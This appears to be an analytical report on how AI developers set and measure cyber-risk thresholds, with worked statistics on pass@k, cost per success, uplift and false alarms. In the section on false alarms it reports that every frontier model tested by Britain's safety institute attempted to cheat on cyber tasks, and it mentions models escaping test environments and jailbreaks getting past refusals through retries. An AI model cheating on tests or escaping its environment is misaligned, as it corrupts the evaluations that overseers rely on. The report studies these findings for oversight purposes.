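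These results show that the attacks are possible. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the attacks took, what they cost, how much the experts guided the model or how many other targets it failed against. One browser and one operating system also fall short of the "many" systems in the definition. Irregular, whose tests OpenAI also used, found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings could be compatible if the testers meant different things by "hardened", which the threshold doesn't define.

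No published score separates High from Critical either. On ExploitGym, OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it classed as High. On the FrontierCyber benchmark, Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's result is about 1.4 times Sol's on the first benchmark and 2.5 times Sol's on the second. Nobody could have told from these numbers alone that a threshold lay between the two models. OpenAI's decision seems reasonable to me, but it rests much more on experts' judgement of a few severe successes than on any benchmark score.

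OpenAI released Astra even though it had crossed the threshold, but restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. With its new safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. Sol refused 59%. Astra's average also hides the effect of retries. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one in a set of ten would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also has other defences, including classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often an attacker would get useful help.

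### The numbers in system cards

Developers report the test results behind these decisions in system cards and launch announcements, using a mix of statistics. The table lists some from this report's cyber evidence, along with SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code.

| Test | Reported for | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Anthropic's models | success rate over ten attempts per challenge |
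| Firefox 147 | Anthropic's models | share of 250 attempts reaching each of two severity levels |
| OSS-Fuzz entry points | Anthropic's models | number of targets reaching each severity tier |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI's models | share of tasks solved on the first attempt, and within four |
| V8 flaws from June–August 2026 | OpenAI's models | rate of running the attacker's code, with tokens used |
| Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | OpenAI's models | mean success rate and cost per success |

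The meaning of a score depends on the statistic used. Axios reports that OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If 76% is a mean over single attempts, the newer model succeeds on most attempts. If it is the share of tasks solved at least once in twelve attempts, the mean success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 11% to 76%. It would be 11% if all the tasks were equally hard for the model, and 76% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

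Reporting two values of k removes much of this ambiguity, as the SRE-Bench results show:

| Model | First attempt | Within four attempts | Within four, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |

Extra attempts helped Sol far less than they would have if its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, so many of the tasks it failed must have been ones it could rarely or never solve. Astra mostly failed by chance on tasks it could solve on another attempt. After four attempts, the share of tasks still unsolved was about 39 times as large for Sol as for Astra. Results from repeated attempts are more useful than first-attempt scores for deciding on safeguards, and the extra runs cost little compared with a new benchmark.

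Budgets are harder to compare because developers disclose them unevenly. The study of published patches gave its token limits and the dollar cost of each kind of success, and the ExploitBench paper gave its turn limit and cost per attempt. For the newer V8 flaws, OpenAI reported success against output tokens. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, puts Astra's best result at nearly 40% with about 75,000 tokens and Sol's at around 12% with nearly 140,000. If those are tokens per attempt, Astra needed about 190,000 tokens per success and Sol about 1.2 million. By that measure, Astra's advantage was more than sixfold, nearly twice its advantage in success rate.

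OpenAI measured those Astra results with the access it gives approved defenders, and the default public version would refuse more requests. Testing with the defenders' access is the right choice for estimating ability, but an evaluator would have to repeat the test with the public safeguards on to estimate what an ordinary user could do.

### Restricting Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy probably had no cyber threshold when the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The July version has none, and the list of changes since April doesn't mention removing one. Anthropic restricted the model at its own discretion. An update on 2 April had made explicit that it could take measures the policy did not require, such as pausing development, whenever it thought them appropriate.

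A threshold based on Cybench or CyberGym would probably not have led to the same decision. The large differences between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 appeared in tests that counted working exploits and full takeovers. Anthropic could act on these differences because it had built the tests and was free to decide that the results mattered. In this case, discretion worked better than a fixed rule on a saturated benchmark would have.

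The same freedom would have let Anthropic release the model without restrictions. The policy didn't tie a 72% rate of working exploits, or ten takeovers in 7,000 attempts, to any particular response. This makes it harder to hold a company to its framework, however good its judgement was this time. The first version of the policy was stricter in principle. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

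### A research threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is much more specific. A developer meets it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A developer would also meet it if it came to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the previous rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

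Twice the rate means as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. Progress has to be at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count unless the rate of progress also doubles.

Anthropic gives an example in effective compute. If the baseline is a ninefold increase per year, a doubled rate would be about 81-fold per year, because two years at the baseline multiply to 9 × 9. Extending the baseline by addition would instead give 17 times the starting level after two years (1 + 8 + 8), so a 17-fold year would count as a doubling. Multiplication is the natural choice for compute, but the threshold is about "aggregate capabilities", for which no scale is obviously right. Whether the threshold has been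 met therefore depends partly on how the company extends its baseline.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold. It acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

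According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the estimate can't settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold.

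On 26 October, in documents for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns where the research is heading.

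The words "or expect" make this possible, and they are useful because benchmark results describe models whose development has already finished. A company that waits for those results to show a doubling will respond late, while a forecast can give it time to prepare. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's reason was that such information could help other developers speed up.

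The consequences of crossing the threshold are also less clear than the announcement suggests. The policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and systematic checks of the models' alignment. It also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. The wording doesn't make clear whether that review is already compulsory if the company as a whole has met the threshold but its newest released model has not.

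### What the law adds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes two laws that rely on companies' safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is unclear what would count as one. According to GovAI, New York's RAISE Act also builds on company frameworks.

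Under California's approach, a vague framework is hard to violate. Suppose a company makes ten attempts at a severe task, sees no success and releases the model, when a hundred attempts would have revealed a 3% success rate. A regulator would have a clear case if the company's framework had promised a hundred attempts, but if it had promised only an appropriate evaluation, the company could argue that ten were appropriate.

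Companies have also started to separate their legal documents from their safety policies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. It depends on legal computation thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise handles legal definitions in separate documents. Computation is easy to count, which suits a law that has to define whom it covers, but it doesn't measure whether a model has begun to produce working exploits ten times as often.

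### Outside assessments of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed grading of the frameworks, scored those of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and found them far below the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

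The weakest area, even with the best practices combined, was risk analysis and evaluation, which includes turning a tolerable level of risk into measurable limits. The graders wanted each company to state the probability and severity of the greatest risk it would accept, then pair an indicator that measures the danger with one that measures the safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model produces working exploits in more than 1% of attempts on a given set of targets, its safeguards will stop 99.9% of attempts to misuse it. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

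A company with low marks may still handle risk well. The graders scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. The assessment also predates the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, but the new version seems unlikely to score better on measurable limits because it replaces lists of required controls with general arguments for safety.

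Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, also want thresholds to be quantitative, but they argue that a model's capabilities alone can't determine the risk. They propose Bayesian networks, which represent a chain of causes as linked variables, such as a model's ability, attackers' access to it, the strength of defences and the resulting damage. Each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. New evidence about one variable, such as a benchmark result or a report of a real attack, updates the estimates for the others.

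A small hypothetical example shows how this would treat failed attempts. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model can exploit a certain kind of target once in 100 attempts, and an 80% chance that it never can. Each failure makes the first possibility a little less likely:

| Failed attempts | Chance that the model has the 1% success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 8% |
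| 500 | 0.2% |

Ten failures barely change the network's estimate, so a short test would not give false reassurance. The network could combine the 8% that remains after 100 failures with the chance that attackers would get access and that defences would fail, whereas a pass/fail threshold would discard that 8%.

The main difficulty is where the starting numbers come from. If the experts had begun at 60% instead of 20%, 100 failures would have left a 35% chance, which could easily reverse a decision about safeguards. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge important limitations of the networks. They demonstrate the approach on phishing, where criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, and they do not propose a specific threshold. For rare exploits, an evaluator using the approach would at least have to write down how many attempts failed and how much those failures should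 count.

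## Which metrics thresholds should rest on

The choice of metric for a threshold can matter more than the number. In the earlier benchmark of 90 ordinary and ten severe tasks, a new model raised the success rate on severe tasks from 0.2% to 6%. Suppose each attempt costs $20, the ten severe tasks are equally hard, and an evaluator makes ten attempts at each, 100 in all.

| Metric | Old model | New model |
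|---|---|---|
| Mean score over all 100 tasks | 63.0% | 65.4% |
| Pass@50 on a severe task | 9.5% | 95.5% |
| Expected cost per severe success | $10,000 | $333 |
| Average number of severe successes in the 100 attempts | 0.2 | 6 |
| Chance of seeing no severe success in the 100 attempts | 82% | 0.2% |
| 95% upper bound on the severe rate, after a typical result | 3.0% (0 of 100) | 11.5% (6 of 100) |
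| Expected harm from 10,000 attempts, at $100,000 per success | $2 million | $60 million |

The upper bound rises only about fourfold, because 100 failures can't distinguish a 0.2% success rate from one of nearly 3%.

### The case for each metric

A threshold has to separate one model from the next, and the mean score does this poorly. A threshold of 65% would catch the new model, but it would also catch a model that had improved only on ordinary tasks. With one attempt per task, chance alone typically moves this mean by about four points, more than the whole rise. The mean is more useful over several generations of models, where it roughly tracks capability and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Developers also already publish it.

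Pass@k is an attacker's chance of success if the attacker can make k independent attempts and recognise a success. At $20 per attempt, pass@50 is the chance of success on a budget of $1,000. But nobody knows how much an attacker will spend. A budget of $10,000 buys 500 attempts, and pass@500 is 63% for the old model and almost 100% for the new one. A threshold of 50% would restrict only the new model if the evaluator assumed a budget of $1,000, but both models if the evaluator assumed $10,000.

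Expected cost per success avoids choosing k. The argument for it is:

1. An attacker who can retry freely will eventually succeed, so the success rate matters only because it affects the price.
2. Attackers act when a success is worth more to them than it costs.
3. The price of a success therefore shows who could afford an attack and who would find it worthwhile.

Irregular adds that evaluators can tie a cost limit to the resources of real groups more easily than a limit on turns. This second premise is the weak one, because computation is only part of the cost of an attack. A thief also needs servers, time and a way to launder the money. Falling prices can also push an old model over the threshold without any change in its ability. The model would then be more dangerous, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

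A count of successes at the top severity tier is the most direct evidence of ability. If the tier marks serious harm and a checker has confirmed each success, the count shows that the ability exists without a statistical model. But the count grows with the amount of testing. The old model would average two severe successes in 1,000 attempts, so a rule of "no more than one takeover" would discourage developers from running more tests. A count can work as a threshold only if the rule also fixes the targets and the number of attempts.

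An upper confidence bound gives developers the opposite incentive. If a threshold exists to provide assurance, the developer should have to show that the success rate is low, and more failed attempts help show that. But harmless models also fail this test until someone runs enough attempts. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the old model would have to fail about 300 times in a row, which would happen only 55% of the time. The bound also applies only to the tasks, tools and budgets in the test.

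Expected harm is the success rate times the number of attempts times the damage per success. It comes closest to what a regulator cares about, but two of its three inputs are guesses. If attackers might make 1,000 to 100,000 attempts, and each success could cause $10,000 to $1 million of damage, the old model's expected harm lies between $20,000 and $200 million. That ten-thousandfold range is far wider than the thirtyfold difference between the models. Expected harm is still useful for comparing two models, because the same guesses apply to both and cancel out.

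### Measuring what people can do with a model

All of these metrics describe a model working alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for measuring harmful capability uplift instead, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do with ordinary tools. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is:

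U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If people alone never succeed, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This sign can be false when there are few participants. If 20 people all fail, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 14%.

The case for basing thresholds on uplift is strong in principle, because most attackers are people using tools, and a model adds no danger if they could do equally well without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only internet access. The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which appears to be a ratio of odds, since the accuracies themselves differ by a factor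 of about 3.4. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology test, a factor of 5.4, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, a factor of 4.0. Only the virology result would exceed a threshold of fivefold uplift.

Uplift studies are poorly suited to rare successes because they need so many participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying, and give fivefold uplift as an example. To meet that standard, a study needs about 30 people in each group if the success rate rises from 10% unaided to 50%, but about 470 if it rises from 1% to 5%. Such studies can also take months, and participants must work on safe substitutes for the real task.

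To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on public benchmarks, based on how the two were related in earlier studies. But if the benchmarks are saturated or mostly contain ordinary tasks, a jump in severe successes will barely change the prediction.

Uplift studies are still a useful check on tests of models alone. *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. Working alone, the agent did not get a foothold on any internal machine. A threshold based only on the agent's own intrusions would therefore have missed any help it gave the people who used it.

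A study that recruits only novices could miss the largest uplift. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that groups with moderate skills and resources probably gain most from AI, because they can check and use what a model produces. Less skilled criminals often can't recognise its mistakes.

### Matching the metric to the threat

When criminals can keep trying poorly defended targets, a threshold should rest on the expected cost per success. In the example, the fall in that cost from $10,000 to $333 could make small companies worth attacking. Only the new model would fall below a $1,000 threshold.

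Reliability matters more for an operation with a single chance, such as a spy agency's attempt to break into a closely watched system. The new model would fail 94% of the time, so it would be a poor choice despite its thirtyfold improvement.

Many real operations combine steps that an attacker can retry with steps that allow only one attempt. An attacker can develop an exploit through hundreds of attempts on a private copy of the software and then use it once. Evaluators should therefore measure the effort needed to prepare an attack separately from the success rate of carrying it out undetected, because a first-attempt success rate for the whole operation would understate what a patient attacker could do.

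If even one occurrence of an outcome would be intolerable, the threshold should use an upper bound on the success rate, because an estimate of zero from a short test gives too little assurance. But testing alone can rarely give enough assurance. Suppose attackers will make 10,000 attempts and society will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. The success rate must then be below about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million test attempts without a success, which would cost $60 million at $20 each.

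Safeguards reduce the amount of testing needed. If they stop 99% of attempts regardless of which would have succeeded, only 100 attempts get through, and the success rate has to be below one in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 test runs without a success, which would cost $600,000. A threshold for catastrophic outcomes should therefore combine the upper bound with evidence about safeguards and access. It should also trigger on partial progress, since a complete success may happen in the world before evaluators see one.

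### False alarms

A rare success in a test may be due to luck, a grading error or cheating. In its cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, meaning the model acted outside the scope of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4.

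When real successes are rare, false successes from cheating can easily outnumber them. If a model cheats in 10% of attempts and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of those, 0.5% of attempts will be false successes. That is more than double the old model's true rate on severe tasks. But when there are only six successes in 100 attempts, an expert can read all six transcripts to check for cheating. If a model escapes its test environment to get the answer, the escape itself may also deserve attention.

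A rule can reduce the remaining false alarms by calling for more testing after the first success. Suppose a success rate of 0.2% is acceptable and 6% is not. The table compares three rules for the 100 attempts at severe tasks.

| Rule | False alarm with the old model | New model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict after any success | 18% | 0.2% |
| Restrict after three successes | 0.1% | 6% |
| After any success, make 300 more attempts and restrict if at least three succeed | 0.4% | 0.2% |

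The two-stage rule has nearly the lowest error rate in both columns. The extra 300 attempts would cost $6,000, but the old model would need them only 18% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. How much more determines how cautious the rule should be. If a miss does 20 times as much damage as wrongly restricting a safe model, restrictions are worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Frequent false alarms also do less obvious harm, since people may learn to ignore the warnings.

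### Gaming by choice of k

A developer can make the same model look weak or strong by choosing k. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index use several values. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task, it will score:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10% |
| Pass@8 | 57% |
| Pass@12 | 72% |
| Pass@16 | 81% |

A developer could report pass@1 to avoid crossing a threshold, or pass@16 to advertise its model. Small differences in method also matter. OpenAI has described making 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag task and recording pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the 12 most successful attempts, the result is equivalent to pass@16, because the best 12 would include a success whenever any of the 16 attempts succeeded.

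Evaluation reports should give the number of attempts and successes for each task, so that anyone can calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts. A threshold rule should also set the token limit, the list of tasks and k before the evaluation starts. A developer could still use weak prompts or tools, so an outside evaluator should repeat at least some of the attempts.

### The expense of testing

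Irregular suggests spending on evaluations in proportion to the damage that misuse could do. By that standard, the $2,000 for 100 severe attempts in the example is trivial, while only an extreme danger could justify the $60 million for a one-in-a-million bound.

Evaluators can also use the tool introduced in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which ends a set of runs once the estimated success rate is precise enough or its uncertainty has stopped changing. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, this saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the purpose of a test may be to find a single rare success.

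In the example, ten attempts at each of the 90 ordinary tasks would take 900 runs. Saving 57% of these would free 513 runs for the severe tasks, about five times the original 100. The saving might be smaller, since AISI notes that evaluations with fewer planned runs have less to cut.

### The gap between capability and harm

The hardest objection to answer is that rare successes in a laboratory may do little harm outside it. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the number of newly published vulnerabilities was 45% higher in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to have been exploited was only 10% higher. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) found a 13% rise in known exploited vulnerabilities. METR found the same contrast in other databases and noted that discoveries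 generally rose less in the more severe categories.

Flaws found with AI did not seem especially dangerous either. Of the 1,061 that Garrity identified, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general.

These figures are good evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but weaker evidence that the capability is harmless. Exploitation often comes months or years after publication, as Garrity acknowledges. The list of AI-found flaws comes from people who disclosed them, and attackers don't usually announce how they found a flaw. Counting exploited vulnerabilities also leaves out the number of victims, which could rise sharply even if attackers kept using the same few flaws. Finally, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mostly to defenders. If the restriction worked, attacks would have grown slowly, so slow growth isn't evidence that the restriction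 was unnecessary.

The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

The test ranges also make attacks easier than they would be in practice. AISI's early ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) could help answer this, because it runs an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, and compares defences of increasing sophistication. A threshold could use the success rate without defenders as an early warning and the rate with defenders as a reason for stronger restrictions.

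The best-known sceptical case is curl, where Mythos Preview's scan found only one confirmed vulnerability. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous months. He concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, but noted that curl was only one project.

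Later results were mixed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. The team confirmed five, all low severity, and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. But by then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, while METR counted nine for all of 2025. An October release was due to fix 22, including one of high severity, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. curl had published only two others that serious since 2021.

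Many of those flaws were probably already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it in the spring, so the scan's single confirmed flaw didn't mean that little was left to find. One scan is also closer to one attempt than to a hundred. And the scan tested flaw discovery, while the model's clearest improvement was in exploiting known flaws, so the curl result is weak evidence about a threshold based on working exploits.

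CSIS reports that AI has mostly made existing attacks faster and cheaper, and urges policymakers not to build policy around speculative worst cases. The person who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies still directed every stage of the attack. This is a good reason not to treat a laboratory success rate as a forecast of harm. It doesn't justify waiting for harm before preparing, because safeguards take time to build.

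### Triggering early enough

A threshold should trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level, with enough time left to build the safeguards. If the log-odds of success rise steadily, the right trigger is:

log-odds at the trigger = log-odds at the dangerous level − monthly rise × months needed

Suppose a 6% success rate is dangerous, the log-odds of success rise by 0.4 a month, and safeguards take six months to build. Work on the safeguards should then start when the success rate reaches about 0.6%. If they take four months, it can start at 1.3%. Showing that a model is below 0.6% would take about 500 attempts, all of them failures, and would cost $10,000 at $20 per attempt.

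Developers can also miss the warning if capability jumps between releases. The jump from 0.2% to 6% equals nearly nine months of growth at the assumed rate, so if the new model arrived three months after the old one, no released model would score near the trigger. Developers can reduce this risk by testing unfinished versions during training. They can also set a lower first trigger that leads to a mild response, such as more testing and work on safeguards, and keep restrictions for a higher one.

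Other developers' models limit how long restrictions remain useful. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. People can remove the safeguards from models they download. A closed developer's early warning may therefore give everyone else only a few months to fix their software.

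### A minimal report

Someone deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs enough information to recalculate the main metrics. For the new model in the example, the results might look like this:

| Item | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 at each of 10 severe tasks |
| Successes on each task | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Limit per attempt | 50 million tokens; 12 attempts reached it |
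| Cost | $2,000 in total; $333 per success |
| Highest severity reached | 6 takeovers, 9 partial control, 55 crashes, 30 no progress |
| 95% interval for the average severe rate | 2.2% to 12.6% |

The success counts let readers calculate pass@k for up to ten attempts and see whether one easy task produced most of the successes. Each task also needs its own confidence interval, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If the task descriptions would help attackers, the public version can identify the tasks by number, and the descriptions can go to a regulator.

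The evaluator should also report how they chose the targets, which tools the model had, whether safeguards were on, how many attempts ended in refusal, and who checked the successes. The same results could reflect very different levels of danger depending on these details.

The token limit needs particular care. No model that the UK AI Security Institute tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so tests capped at 10 million would have shown only failures. The institute recommends reporting success at several budgets and treating the result at the largest budget as a lower bound if success is still rising. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would identify by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks.
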